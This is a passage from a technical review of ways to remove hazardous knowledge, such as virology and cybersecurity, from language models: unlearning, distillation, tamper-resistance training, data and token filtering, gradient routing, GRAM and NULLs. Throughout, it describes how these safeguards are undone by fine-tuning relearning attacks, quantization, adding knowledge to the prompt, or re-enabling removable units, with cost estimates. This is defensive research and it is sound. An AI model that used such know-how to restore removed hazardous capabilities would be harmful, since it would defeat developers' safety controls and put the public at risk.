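If the knowledge survives in the old weights, a developer could discard them, as Lee and colleagues propose. They first suppress the capability with an ordinary unlearning method, then train a randomly initialised network to imitate the suppressed model's outputs. The new network is unlikely to acquire a capability that no longer affects those outputs. In the toy network, if a fresh copy were trained only on answers to vaccine questions, nothing in training would lead it to form unit 3. It would still form unit 2, because A depends on it.

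In tests with Korean text and with multiplication and division, the distilled networks relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly than the unlearned originals. Some relearned it almost as slowly as networks trained on filtered data. The results depended on how well the initial unlearning worked. In the arithmetic tests, the model was 62% accurate after RMU on the addition and subtraction it was meant to keep, compared with 80% after MaxEnt, and distillation also worked less well after RMU.

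The obvious disadvantage is the cost of training another network. Lee and colleagues reduce it by damaging the old weights instead of discarding them completely:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ scales it, and $\alpha$ runs from 0, which leaves the weights as they were, to 1, which replaces them entirely. Distillation then repairs the damage. A higher $\alpha$ makes the capability harder to bring back and the repair more expensive. At the strongest setting, the result was as resistant as a network retrained on perfectly filtered data and took 60–80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires somebody to label all of it.

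Sixty per cent of a large pretraining run is still expensive. But developers often distil their large models anyway to get smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and unlearning first would add little to their costs.

The results on WMDP are weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with 2 billion parameters, the method slowed relearning but lowered MMLU accuracy by nearly 5%, and rival methods struck a similar balance between the two. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained too little, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the model's original pretraining used. They may be right, but the strong evidence for distillation comes from small models and rather artificial subjects.

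This is in some tension with Michaud and colleagues' finding that pruning is more efficient than distillation. Pruning is efficient because it reuses the old weights, but unwanted capabilities tend to survive in those weights. That is fine for a developer who wants a small Python model, but for one who wants to remove virology, the efficiency may not be worth the risk that some of the capability remains.

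### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers keep the old weights and try to make later fine-tuning fail. Tamper-resistant safeguards (TAR) simulate attacks during training and adjust the model so that the simulated attacker makes little progress, which takes a lot of computation. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights at which small changes barely affect the outputs, so an attacker has to change them more. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* cites a result in which SAM, combined with an unlearning loss, matched TAR with much less computation. A third method, RepNoise, adds noise to the model's representations of harmful material.

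These defences have tended to fail when attackers put in more effort or change their method. Lee and colleagues found that both SAM and RepNoise deteriorated considerably under longer fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger fully reversed RepNoise by searching over more learning rates and training lengths, and they note that TAR's developers found it vulnerable to fine-tuning methods that change only a few parameters. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) concludes that current safeguards of this kind leave harmful knowledge from pretraining in the model, where attacks without fine-tuning can still reach it.

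The defences are also hard to compare because each paper uses its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix this by running the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models.

The most encouraging recent result is from Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, who began by asking why fine-tuning undoes unlearning so easily. They examined the directions in which a model's representations vary from text to text. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation and reflect what many texts have in common. Unlearning mostly changes the representations along these directions, and fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of the change. In a simplified mathematical model of training, they derive the share of the change along direction $k$ that an attacker reverses in $T$ steps as roughly

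$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. If one direction has a hundredth of the variance of another, undoing the change along it takes a hundred times as many steps.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore subtracts the dominant directions before computing the unlearning loss, which forces the changes into the minor ones. They combine it with the earlier technique CIR, which removes dominant directions from the gradient. They tested these techniques on Llama-3.1-8B with Deeb and Roger's procedure. The table gives percentage accuracy on the cybersecurity questions. "MLP Breaking" is an unlearning loss that pushes the outputs of the MLP layers away from their original directions.

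| Method | MMLU | WMDP-Cyber after unlearning | WMDP-Cyber after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3 | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

RMU lost almost all its effect after retraining, and adding MCU alone barely helped. The full combination kept far more of its effect and barely lowered the MMLU score. It did even better on the biology questions, where accuracy after retraining was 26.4%, close to guessing, compared with 64.0% for the original model. Adding MCU also reduced recovery in two other models of similar size, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

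This is a large improvement on the methods Deeb and Roger studied in 2024, but it doesn't yet show that the capability is gone. Besides the retraining, Xiao and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on the model's representations. They left jailbreaks and quantization for future work. Quantization, which stores weights at lower precision, is common and can revive forgotten knowledge.

Deeb and Roger warned that their test could miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, because learning to reveal some facts would then not help with the others. Xiao and colleagues describe the minor directions as storing information specific to individual examples, so unlearning along those directions might erase the facts, or it might hide them one by one, which the test has trouble detecting. Deeb and Roger did build a model that hid individual birthdays while still revealing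 others, and retraining exposed the hidden ones, but they were unsure whether this would carry over to more natural cases.

The test is also limited to facts. Deeb and Roger point out that a skill such as coding is hard to divide into independent parts, one for retraining and one for testing. A low WMDP-Cyber score after retraining is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could still learn to write a working exploit with a little help.

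## Filtering the training data so that a capability is never learned

A developer can remove an unwanted subject from the training data before training begins, whereas unlearning starts from a network that has already learned it. A classifier labels each document, the developer drops the documents on that subject, and the model trains as usual on the rest.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. Their classifier scored each document for harmfulness, and they dropped everything above a threshold. The filtered model got 30.8% of WMDP questions right, compared with 33.7% for an unfiltered one. Since guessing gives 25%, filtering removed about a third of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance. Scores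 on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. With stricter thresholds, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology.

Chen and colleagues found it hard to predict which classifier would make a good filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written rules, was the best at sorting synthetic test documents. Running it on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they tried it as a second check after a smaller classifier. This two-step filter slightly raised the model's score on the dangerous questions, and the smaller classifier worked better alone. The researchers suspect the synthetic documents were too unlike real training data.

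### The standard for removal, and its price

Researchers judge other removal methods against filtering because a model cannot have hidden knowledge of a fact that was never in its training data. If the developer removes every document that reveals an unguessable answer, the weights hold no information about that answer, which meets Deeb and Roger's strict definition of removal. But the model may learn the answer from a single document the developer misses.

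Roland and colleagues call separately filtered models the gold standard for access control, but each capability profile needs its own training run. If customers can have any combination of $n$ restricted subjects, there are $2^n$ profiles, so four subjects make 16. They limited themselves to five profiles, for which filtering took five times the training compute of their modular method. Frontier developers struggle to afford even one such run, so training a separate model for each profile is infeasible for them.

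A developer could save some of the cost by training one model on filtered data and then training a separate copy further on each restricted subject. It would still have to keep every copy running, including those that hardly anyone uses.

### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering could keep models from learning the biology that WMDP covers. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and each run took about five days on 128 high-end graphics processors.

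The filter first searches each document for 6,178 terms that a language model extracted from papers on hazardous topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 91% of the total, pass without further checks. A small classifier then selects which of the rest to drop. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

They compared two versions of the filter. The "strong" filter skips the classifier and drops every document with two or more listed terms, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The "weak" filter does the same for most of training but uses the classifier in the final stage, when the model trains on 50 billion tokens of more scientific text.

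Some of WMDP's biology questions can be answered without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of them right, and three language models all answered nearly a third correctly without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that all three models had answered this way. They also made a version that presents the four options separately and counts the one to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. The table gives percentage accuracy, and guessing gives 25% on both biology tests.

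| Training data | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

Filtering hardly changed the models' general scores. When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Their higher multiple-choice scores may partly reflect shortcuts that the repair missed.

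O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on WMDP's collection of papers on hazardous topics, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with post-training defences. One of those defences, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it taught the filtered models no hazardous biology. This is the clearest contrast with unlearning, where a few unrelated examples can bring the subject back.

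Ten thousand steps is still not much for a determined attacker. The attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think finding good data would be the bigger obstacle. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and questions, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect.

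### The labelling problem in numbers

Precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous, and recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter flags. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' tests, the word list alone had a precision of 44% and a recall of 98%. Suppose a developer applies a filter this accurate to a million documents, of which 36,000 are hazardous (an illustrative rate):

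- It flags 0.98 × 36,000 = 35,280 of the hazardous documents.
- It flags 35,280 ÷ 0.44, or about 80,000, documents in all.
- About 45,000 of the documents it discards are harmless.
- It misses 720 hazardous ones.

The filter removes more harmless documents than hazardous ones, including a good deal of ordinary medicine, because the listed terms include "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly". Adding a classifier would keep many of the 45,000 harmless documents but let more hazardous ones through. O'Brien and colleagues used a lenient classifier in both stages of training and removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents.

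The 44% figure may not hold for a real corpus. Hazardous documents made up more than a third of the test set, and many of the others were biology papers, which are easy to confuse with hazardous ones. Both kinds are much rarer on the open web.

The harm from the missed 720 is harder to estimate. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to keep small models from learning Spanish by filtering a collection of English and Spanish stories. The models' Spanish improved quickly when even a little of it got through the filter. A method that confines Spanish to removable parameters was less sensitive to missing labels. They also cite evidence that the number of bad examples needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If so, the same error rate would matter more in a larger corpus, because more bad examples would be missed.

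### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Some of the waste comes from dropping whole documents, since an article on hydroponic farming may mention *E. coli* and salmonella in only one sentence. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their document classifier marked 18% of a web corpus as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. About 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token, so a document filter also leaves a lot of medical content in the training data.

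They therefore trained a classifier to label single tokens and tried two ways of using the labels. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but gets no training in predicting them. If $m_t$ is 1 for a medical token and 0 for any other, the training loss is

$$L = -\sum_t (1 - m_t)\,\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before token $x_t$. In token removal, a placeholder also takes the place of each medical token, so the model never reads it. This leaves gaps in the text, but it prevents the model from picking up medicine through the context.

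Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared filtered models with unfiltered ones. An unfiltered model would need about one seven-thousandth of the compute to predict medical text as badly as their largest model trained with token removal, and about one thirtieth to match the largest trained with document filtering. Both effects grew with model size. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and one model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology but not in more distant subjects.

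The figure of 7,000 describes how little the model knows, and teaching it the subject takes much less training than the figure suggests. To catch up with an unfiltered model through fine-tuning, the 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as one unlearned with RMU, and the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. Shilov and colleagues, who removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, found a ratio of about seven for document filtering. Filtering seems to resist relearning better than unlearning does, but how much better depends heavily on the subject, the model and the filter.

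Labelling errors also weaken token filtering. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could partly make up for a poor classifier by setting it to discard more text, since larger models can learn the subjects they are meant to learn from what remains. But this also made the models somewhat worse at everything else.

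After refusal training, the model filtered by token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. Rathi and Radford think it could recognise medical questions without knowing medicine because it only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. Smaller filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would struggle to set different rules for two subjects filtered out together.

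For closed models, Rathi and Radford suggest offering the filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. The developer could make the fully capable model by training the filtered one further on the removed text. Rathi and Radford expect this to be fairly efficient for the developer but still expensive for an attacker. Part of the developer's advantage is that it already has the text.

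### Viral proteins

Filtering is also the usual safeguard for biological models, whose developers typically publish the weights. A protein language model trains on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and learns to fill in hidden ones. It can then help predict how a mutation will affect a protein. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using an established design called ESM-2. The narrowest filter they tested removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms.

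The effect of filtering again grew with scale, mostly because the unfiltered models improved faster. Maiwald and colleagues compared the models' rankings of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with all viral proteins removed from the training data. For non-viral proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way. Roland and colleagues saw the same pattern in language models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with scale on the removed subjects and was small on the rest.

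The protection was uneven, however. In the largest model, retroviruses accounted for about three-quarters of the lost ability to fill in viral sequences. Mutation predictions for the influenza family barely changed. A developer who looked only at the average could think that the filter had made the model noticeably worse at predicting influenza mutations.

Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance, for under $80 of computing even at 3 billion parameters. The cost rose with model size because larger models had more lost performance to recover, but Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so the exact trend is uncertain. They also estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for somebody who already had suitable text. For proteins, obtaining the data would not be an obstacle for an attacker, because most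 of it is in public databases.

### Subjects without clean edges

Chen and colleagues leave open how precisely anyone can target dual-use information, and O'Brien and colleagues avoid the question by using the WMDP benchmark to define what to remove. Better classifiers won't settle whether to remove a paper that helps both vaccine designers and people who want to modify a virus, because the developer still has to decide who should lose access to what. Token filtering can keep the harmless sentences around a dangerous passage, but if a single fact has both safe and dangerous uses, it cannot remove one use and keep the other.

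Filtering also depends on a capability coming from particular documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is true of precise scientific facts, which appear in a small share of the data. They doubt it is true of tendencies such as toxicity, since other researchers have found that models trained on data with toxic text filtered out were sometimes easier to attack. Skills are probably in between. As the protein models grew larger, those trained without viral data still improved about 36% as much on viral mutations as the unfiltered models did, presumably because viral proteins have a lot in common with others. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the most strictly filtered large model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins alone, it closed 63% of its original gap on viral ones.

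This is a more serious problem for cybersecurity than for virology. A model that is very good at reading and writing code may work out how to exploit a flaw without having seen any text about hacking, and no developer of a general-purpose model will filter out programming. Rathi and Radford, whose experiments stop at 1.8 billion parameters, also warn that filtering could become less effective again in much larger models, which might learn a subject from a few missed examples.

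### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model can also get the missing knowledge while it is running. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

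They note that an attacker who can find the right passage could simply read it, so the model may add little. That is a fair point when one abstract contains the answer, but it is less reassuring when a capable agent with a search tool could collect and combine many papers. If the model is closed, the developer can at least monitor this. Rathi and Radford expect a model without the background knowledge to need long written reasoning, which would give a safety classifier more to detect.

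O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the same weakness could be useful in a closed model. A company could train one filtered model and keep the dual-use papers in a database that the model can search only for trusted users. The vetted laboratory would then get much of the missing knowledge without a second training run, though reading papers in the prompt may not make the model as skilled as training on them.

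## Confining a capability to removable modules during training

A developer could train a single model on all the data, including virology, and control which parameters learn from which text, rather than train a separate model on filtered data for each profile. If most of the virology knowledge ends up in one group of parameters, the developer can delete that group from the public copy and keep it in the laboratory's copy.

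### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, controlled which parameters each piece of text can change by multiplying gradients by a mask that depends on the text. In its simplest form, the update becomes

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, m(x) \odot \nabla L(\theta; x)$$

where $x$ is a piece of training text and $m(x)$ holds a 1 for every parameter that may learn from it and a 0 for the rest. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each parameter's gradient by its own entry in the mask. The whole network still takes part in predicting the text, and the mask affects only what changes afterwards.

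In the earlier network with three hidden units, a developer could let the examples of modifying a virus update only unit 3. Unit 2, which responds to descriptions of how viruses enter cells, would still form, because answering the vaccine questions also requires it. Deleting unit 3 would remove only what the network had learned from the virus-modification examples. Filtering out those examples would have the same effect, but the developer would have no unit 3 to give to the laboratory.

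Cloud and colleagues turned this into a three-step method called Expand, Route, Ablate (ERA). They add new units to some of the network's layers, train from scratch while steering the gradients of unwanted text towards those units, and then delete them. They then fine-tune the model briefly on the wanted text to repair the damage from the deletion. They tried ERA on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, aiming to remove stories that mention forests, trees or woodlands, which made up a fifth of the total.

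When every forest story had a label, models trained on filtered data resisted retraining best. When some labels were missing, ERA did better than filtering, both before and after the researchers retrained the models on 64 forest stories. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, a blog post, reports that with half the labels missing, ERA raised the loss on forest stories by about 0.5 and filtering by about 0.3. ERA also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew as the researchers routed more text.

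### Absorption

With filtering, the whole network learns about forests from unlabelled forest stories. Gradient routing does better, even though it does not mask the gradients of unlabelled stories, and Cloud and colleagues attribute this to what they call absorption. The labelled stories first build features for trees and forests in the new units. These units are also active on unlabelled forest stories and help to predict them, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct. The rest of the network therefore learns little about forests from them.

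This can only happen if the new units help process unlabelled text. DEMix, an earlier design with a separate expert for each subject, runs one expert at a time and showed no such effect.

In another experiment, the researchers routed a single token, "California", to one position in the list of numbers that the network passes from layer to layer for each token. The tokens that ended up most closely associated with that position included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had not routed.

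They also routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", in a model with 700 million parameters. After deleting the target units and repairing the model, they retrained it on two virology examples. The loss was still 0.182 higher than before on virology text and 0.032 higher on general web text. Excluding the 20 tokens from the measurement lowered the virology increase only to 0.171, so the removal affected more than the labelled tokens. But 0.182 is a small increase, and retraining on two examples is a very weak attack. A commenter on the blog post judged this result much weaker than that of *Deep Ignorance*, which seems fair.

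### Selective gradient masking

Cloud and colleagues applied their masks to the gradients flowing back through the network's activations. This disrupts the training of other layers, and it lets some unwanted text change parameters that will stay in the model. Shilov and colleagues designed selective gradient masking (SGTM) to avoid both problems. It computes all the gradients normally and sets some of them to zero just before the update. Each block of the network has some removable attention heads and MLP units, and there are three rules:

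| Type of text | Parameters used for the prediction | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Forget data | All | Removable only |
| Retain data | All except the removable ones | All except the removable ones |
| Unlabelled data | All | All |

The rule for retain data trains the network to work without its removable part. The rule for unlabelled data allows absorption, and developers can treat any text they are unsure about as unlabelled.

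Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. The forget data were the articles that Wikipedia's own classifier labelled as biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. The labels were imperfect because articles on other subjects also contain some biology. In each block, the researchers reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units for biology.

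After deleting these, they calculated how much compute an ordinary model would need to do equally well. On general subjects such as history and geography, it would need about 6% less than a full training run, so SGTM wastes about that much. On biology it would need 99% less, so SGTM removed slightly more biology knowledge than filtering did. The loss in medicine, chemistry and environmental science was 38%, much larger than in general subjects. Filtering out only the biology articles caused a 7% loss in these neighbouring subjects, and a stricter filter that also removed the neighbouring subjects caused a 67% loss.

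The SGTM model relearned the deleted knowledge slowly. It needed 92 million tokens of biology in fine-tuning to match an ordinary model, compared with 13 million for a model unlearned with RMU. The strictly filtered model also needed 92 million, and the model filtered only for biology needed 85 million. SGTM's resistance may be partly due to its being a slightly worse model in general. Shilov and colleagues therefore also compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, so that all were equally good at general subjects. In that comparison, SGTM relearned at about the same pace as the model filtered only for biology. SGTM seems to resist relearning about as well as filtering does, and much better than unlearning.

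In their English and Spanish experiment, they measured how much unlabelled text leaks into the part of the network that remains after deletion. They left a fifth of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, without labels. After they deleted the Spanish parameters, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on the English stories and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked, whereas with data filtering, all the Spanish that the filter misses counts as leakage. They also found that Spanish text produced its largest relative gradients in the Spanish parameters even with the masks off, which fits the absorption account. Leakage fell as the models grew, but the largest had only 64 million parameters.

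SGTM is better at withholding a capability than at enabling it. The Wikipedia model before deletion was meant for trusted users, but its biology was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute. The removable part was small, and it was the only part that labelled biology text could update. When the researchers enlarged it and let biology text update some shared layers, this compute penalty fell to 30%. Removal became slightly weaker, with an 88% penalty on biology after deletion.

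### GRAM

Roland and colleagues extend the idea to several subjects at once with gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which they published in July 2026. GRAM widens every MLP layer with small modules, one for each restricted subject. If $h_{\text{in}}$ is the list of numbers entering the layer, the output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the large core MLP and $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules. Each $m_i$ is a switch, set to 1 or 0, and the core's switch is always 1. For the public, the layer computes $E_1(h_{\text{in}})$ alone. If $E_2$ is the virology module, the laboratory gets $E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + E_2(h_{\text{in}})$.

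On a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the batch, but the core and the other shared parameters learn from it only with a probability that the developer chooses, which was 50% in the main experiments on real text. On a batch of general text, the shared parameters always learn. With a second probability, which was 20% in the same experiments, one randomly chosen module also takes part and learns.

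The first probability sets how strongly GRAM isolates a subject. Roland and colleagues varied it from 0 to 1 on children's stories, and the model's scores on all topics rose with it. At 0, the model did worst on every topic, including those it was meant to keep. At 1, it did well on those but also stayed good at topics whose modules the researchers had deleted. A developer therefore has to accept somewhat worse performance on the topics the model keeps in order to remove others more cleanly, much as with SGTM.

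The second probability makes general performance depend less on which modules are on. If modules never trained on general text, switching one on made the model worse at general text. If a module was on for every batch of general text, the core came to depend on one and performed badly without it.

### The compute ratio

To calculate the compute ratio, Roland and colleagues record an ordinary model's loss on each subject as it trains and fit a curve $L(s)$ that gives the loss after $s$ steps. Reading the curve backwards, $L^{-1}(\ell)$ is the number of steps the ordinary model needed to reach a loss of $\ell$. The compute ratio of another model is

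$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{model}})}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{ordinary}})}$$

where $\ell_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the ordinary model's loss at the end of training.

Suppose the curve for virology is $L(s) = A\,s^{-0.1}$ and the ordinary model finishes with a loss of 3.0. With its virology module off, a GRAM model has a loss of 3.2. Its compute ratio is then $(3.0/3.2)^{10}$, or about 0.52, so it predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did about halfway through training. With the module on, its loss is 3.015 and its ratio is 0.95. (The numbers are invented, but the real curves have a similar form.)

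As with the children's stories, the ratio for a model that never trained on the subject is a better target than zero, because learning ordinary English and general science already helps a model predict the text of a virology paper.

### Stories and real text

The story experiment used a 26-million-parameter model and two million stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. The compute ratio on those four topics averaged 0.95 with the topic's module on and 0.77 with it off. Fine-tuning on the removed topics raised the second figure to 0.86. Models trained separately on filtered data scored within 0.01 of GRAM on all three measures.

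One test story began with a boy waking to a strange whirring sound outside his home. With the module for alien encounters on, the model continued the story with a glowing object in the yard and a small alien. With the module off, the model could still write about the strange noise, but the boy looked out and saw tiny robots working in the fields instead of an alien.

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens on each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The general text included papers processed in the same way as the restricted ones, so that differences in formatting would not be mistaken for differences in knowledge. Each module had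 49 million parameters.

GRAM used a single training run and again came close to the results of filtering on retained subjects, removed subjects and general text. It also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. In the individual sentences the researchers examined, loss rose mainly on specialist words such as "fission" and "latency", and common words were about as easy to predict as before. The researchers could also turn a module up gradually by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. As the number increased, performance on the module's subject rose smoothly and performance on general text stayed the same.

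They then trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, so, as with filtering, its gap with an ordinary model on the removed subjects widened with scale. This is encouraging, but Roland and colleagues note in their blog post that the larger models are still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. This matters to a developer worried about a fixed level of danger, such as whether a model can help to modify a virus.

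The larger models also recovered less of the removed knowledge when fine-tuned. But the tester used half a million tokens per subject for every model, while the original training text grew with model size. Those tokens equal over 20% of the virology text used to train the smallest model and about 0.2% of that used to train the largest. Some of the added resistance may therefore come from the attack being relatively smaller, and a serious attacker could collect far more text. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover part of the knowledge, as it does with filtered models.

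### Sixteen profiles, and a rival method

Each module can be switched on or off independently, so one training run covers all 16 profiles possible with four restricted subjects. This would be of little use if the modules interfered with each other. GRAM never trains with more than one module on, but when Roland and colleagues switched on all four, the model was as good at virology as with the virology module alone.

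They compared GRAM with training a filtered model further on each restricted subject, but without keeping a full copy for each. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the weights of the base model frozen and trains a small correction to them. For a table of weights $W$, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is a tall, narrow table and $A$ a short, wide one. In the 800-million-parameter model, an MLP weight table has 1,600 × 6,400 entries, about ten million, and an adapter for it has about one million. The developer trains one adapter for each subject and deletes those that a user should not have.

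On the four real subjects, LoRA did about as well as GRAM. The story experiment showed more of a difference:

| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA on a filtered base | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The figures are compute ratios. LoRA has the lowest ratios on removed topics, though this is probably partly because its base model was weaker at stories in general.

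LoRA adapters combined less well. With all four on, the model got worse at every subject. The shape of the modules does not seem to be the cause, because GRAM worked about equally well when the researchers built its modules as LoRA adapters. They have no clear explanation, but GRAM's modules may combine better because its core trains with random modules switched on, whereas a LoRA base is already frozen when the first adapter is added.

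For a developer with accurate labels and only a few profiles, LoRA looks like the more cautious choice, because its shared weights never train on text labelled as virology, whereas GRAM's shared weights trained on about half of the virology batches. LoRA also relies on familiar tools. But it may not have enough capacity for much larger amounts of restricted text, and it depends on the filter to find that text.

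### Half the labels missing

Roland and colleagues tested this dependence by removing half the labels from the training data of 400-million-parameter models. For filtering and LoRA, they treated unlabelled text as general text. For GRAM, they switched on the core and every module for unlabelled text and trained them all on it.

With every restricted subject removed, GRAM's compute ratio on those subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. On general text, its ratio was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for the other two methods. The researchers had to shrink each module to an eighth of its usual size to get this result. They attribute GRAM's advantage to absorption but have not tested that explanation directly.

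This is probably the best argument for GRAM, since no developer has perfect labels for trillions of tokens. But the missing labels were a random half, whereas a real classifier tends to miss the same kinds of document. If it misses all informal discussion of virology, the module will have no labelled examples of such text to learn from. The California and virology-token experiments suggest that absorption can extend to text unlike the labelled examples, but neither shows how far. A July 2026 post, *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, explores using directions in the network's activations, instead of ordinary labels, to decide where learning should go. This worked, but not in realistic settings.

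### Millions of sources

GRAM needs a module for every subject, which is impractical if any one of millions of documents must be removable. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) handles this case by letting documents share removable units in different combinations. Its models, called NULLs, have a backbone of MLP units that are always active and a pool of "sink" units. The name of a document's source seeds a random-number generator, which picks the sink units that are active whenever the model trains on that source.

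Gradient masks are unnecessary. Many sources teach a widely known fact, so it builds up in the backbone. When only one source contains a fact, training on that source briefly moves the backbone toward it, but other text then produces many conflicting updates. The source's sink units get far fewer conflicting updates and learn the fact first, leaving little error for the backbone to correct.

Ghosal and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles, treating each article as a separate source. Every layer had 500 backbone units and 8,000 sink units, and each article activated 100 of the sinks. To unlearn an article, they ran the model with the sinks of the most similar other article in place of its own. The model then lost most of the facts found only in the removed article and kept those that other articles shared, much like a model retrained without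 it. Two conventional unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate.

They also trained a model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, treating the books as one source. With the Harry Potter sinks off, fine-tuning on part of the books improved the model's knowledge of the rest no faster than it did for a model that had never trained on them. Fine-tuning reversed conventional unlearning within ten steps. On four standard benchmarks, NULLs averaged 56.0% and an ordinary model 55.5%, so the design seems to reduce performance little, if at all, at this size.

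The method is better suited to handling a publisher's takedown request than to removing knowledge of virology. A dangerous fact that appears in many papers would be stored in the backbone, so removing any one of those papers would not remove the fact. A developer could define all virology papers as one source, as Ghosal and colleagues did with the books, but would have to do so before training.

If the developer publishes the weights, anyone who knows an article's title could switch its sinks back on, because switching to a different set of sinks changes no weights. The developer could permanently set an article's sink units to zero, but other articles use those units too. Each article uses 100 of the 8,000 units in a layer, so, allowing for overlap, deleting about 55 randomly chosen articles would remove half the pool.

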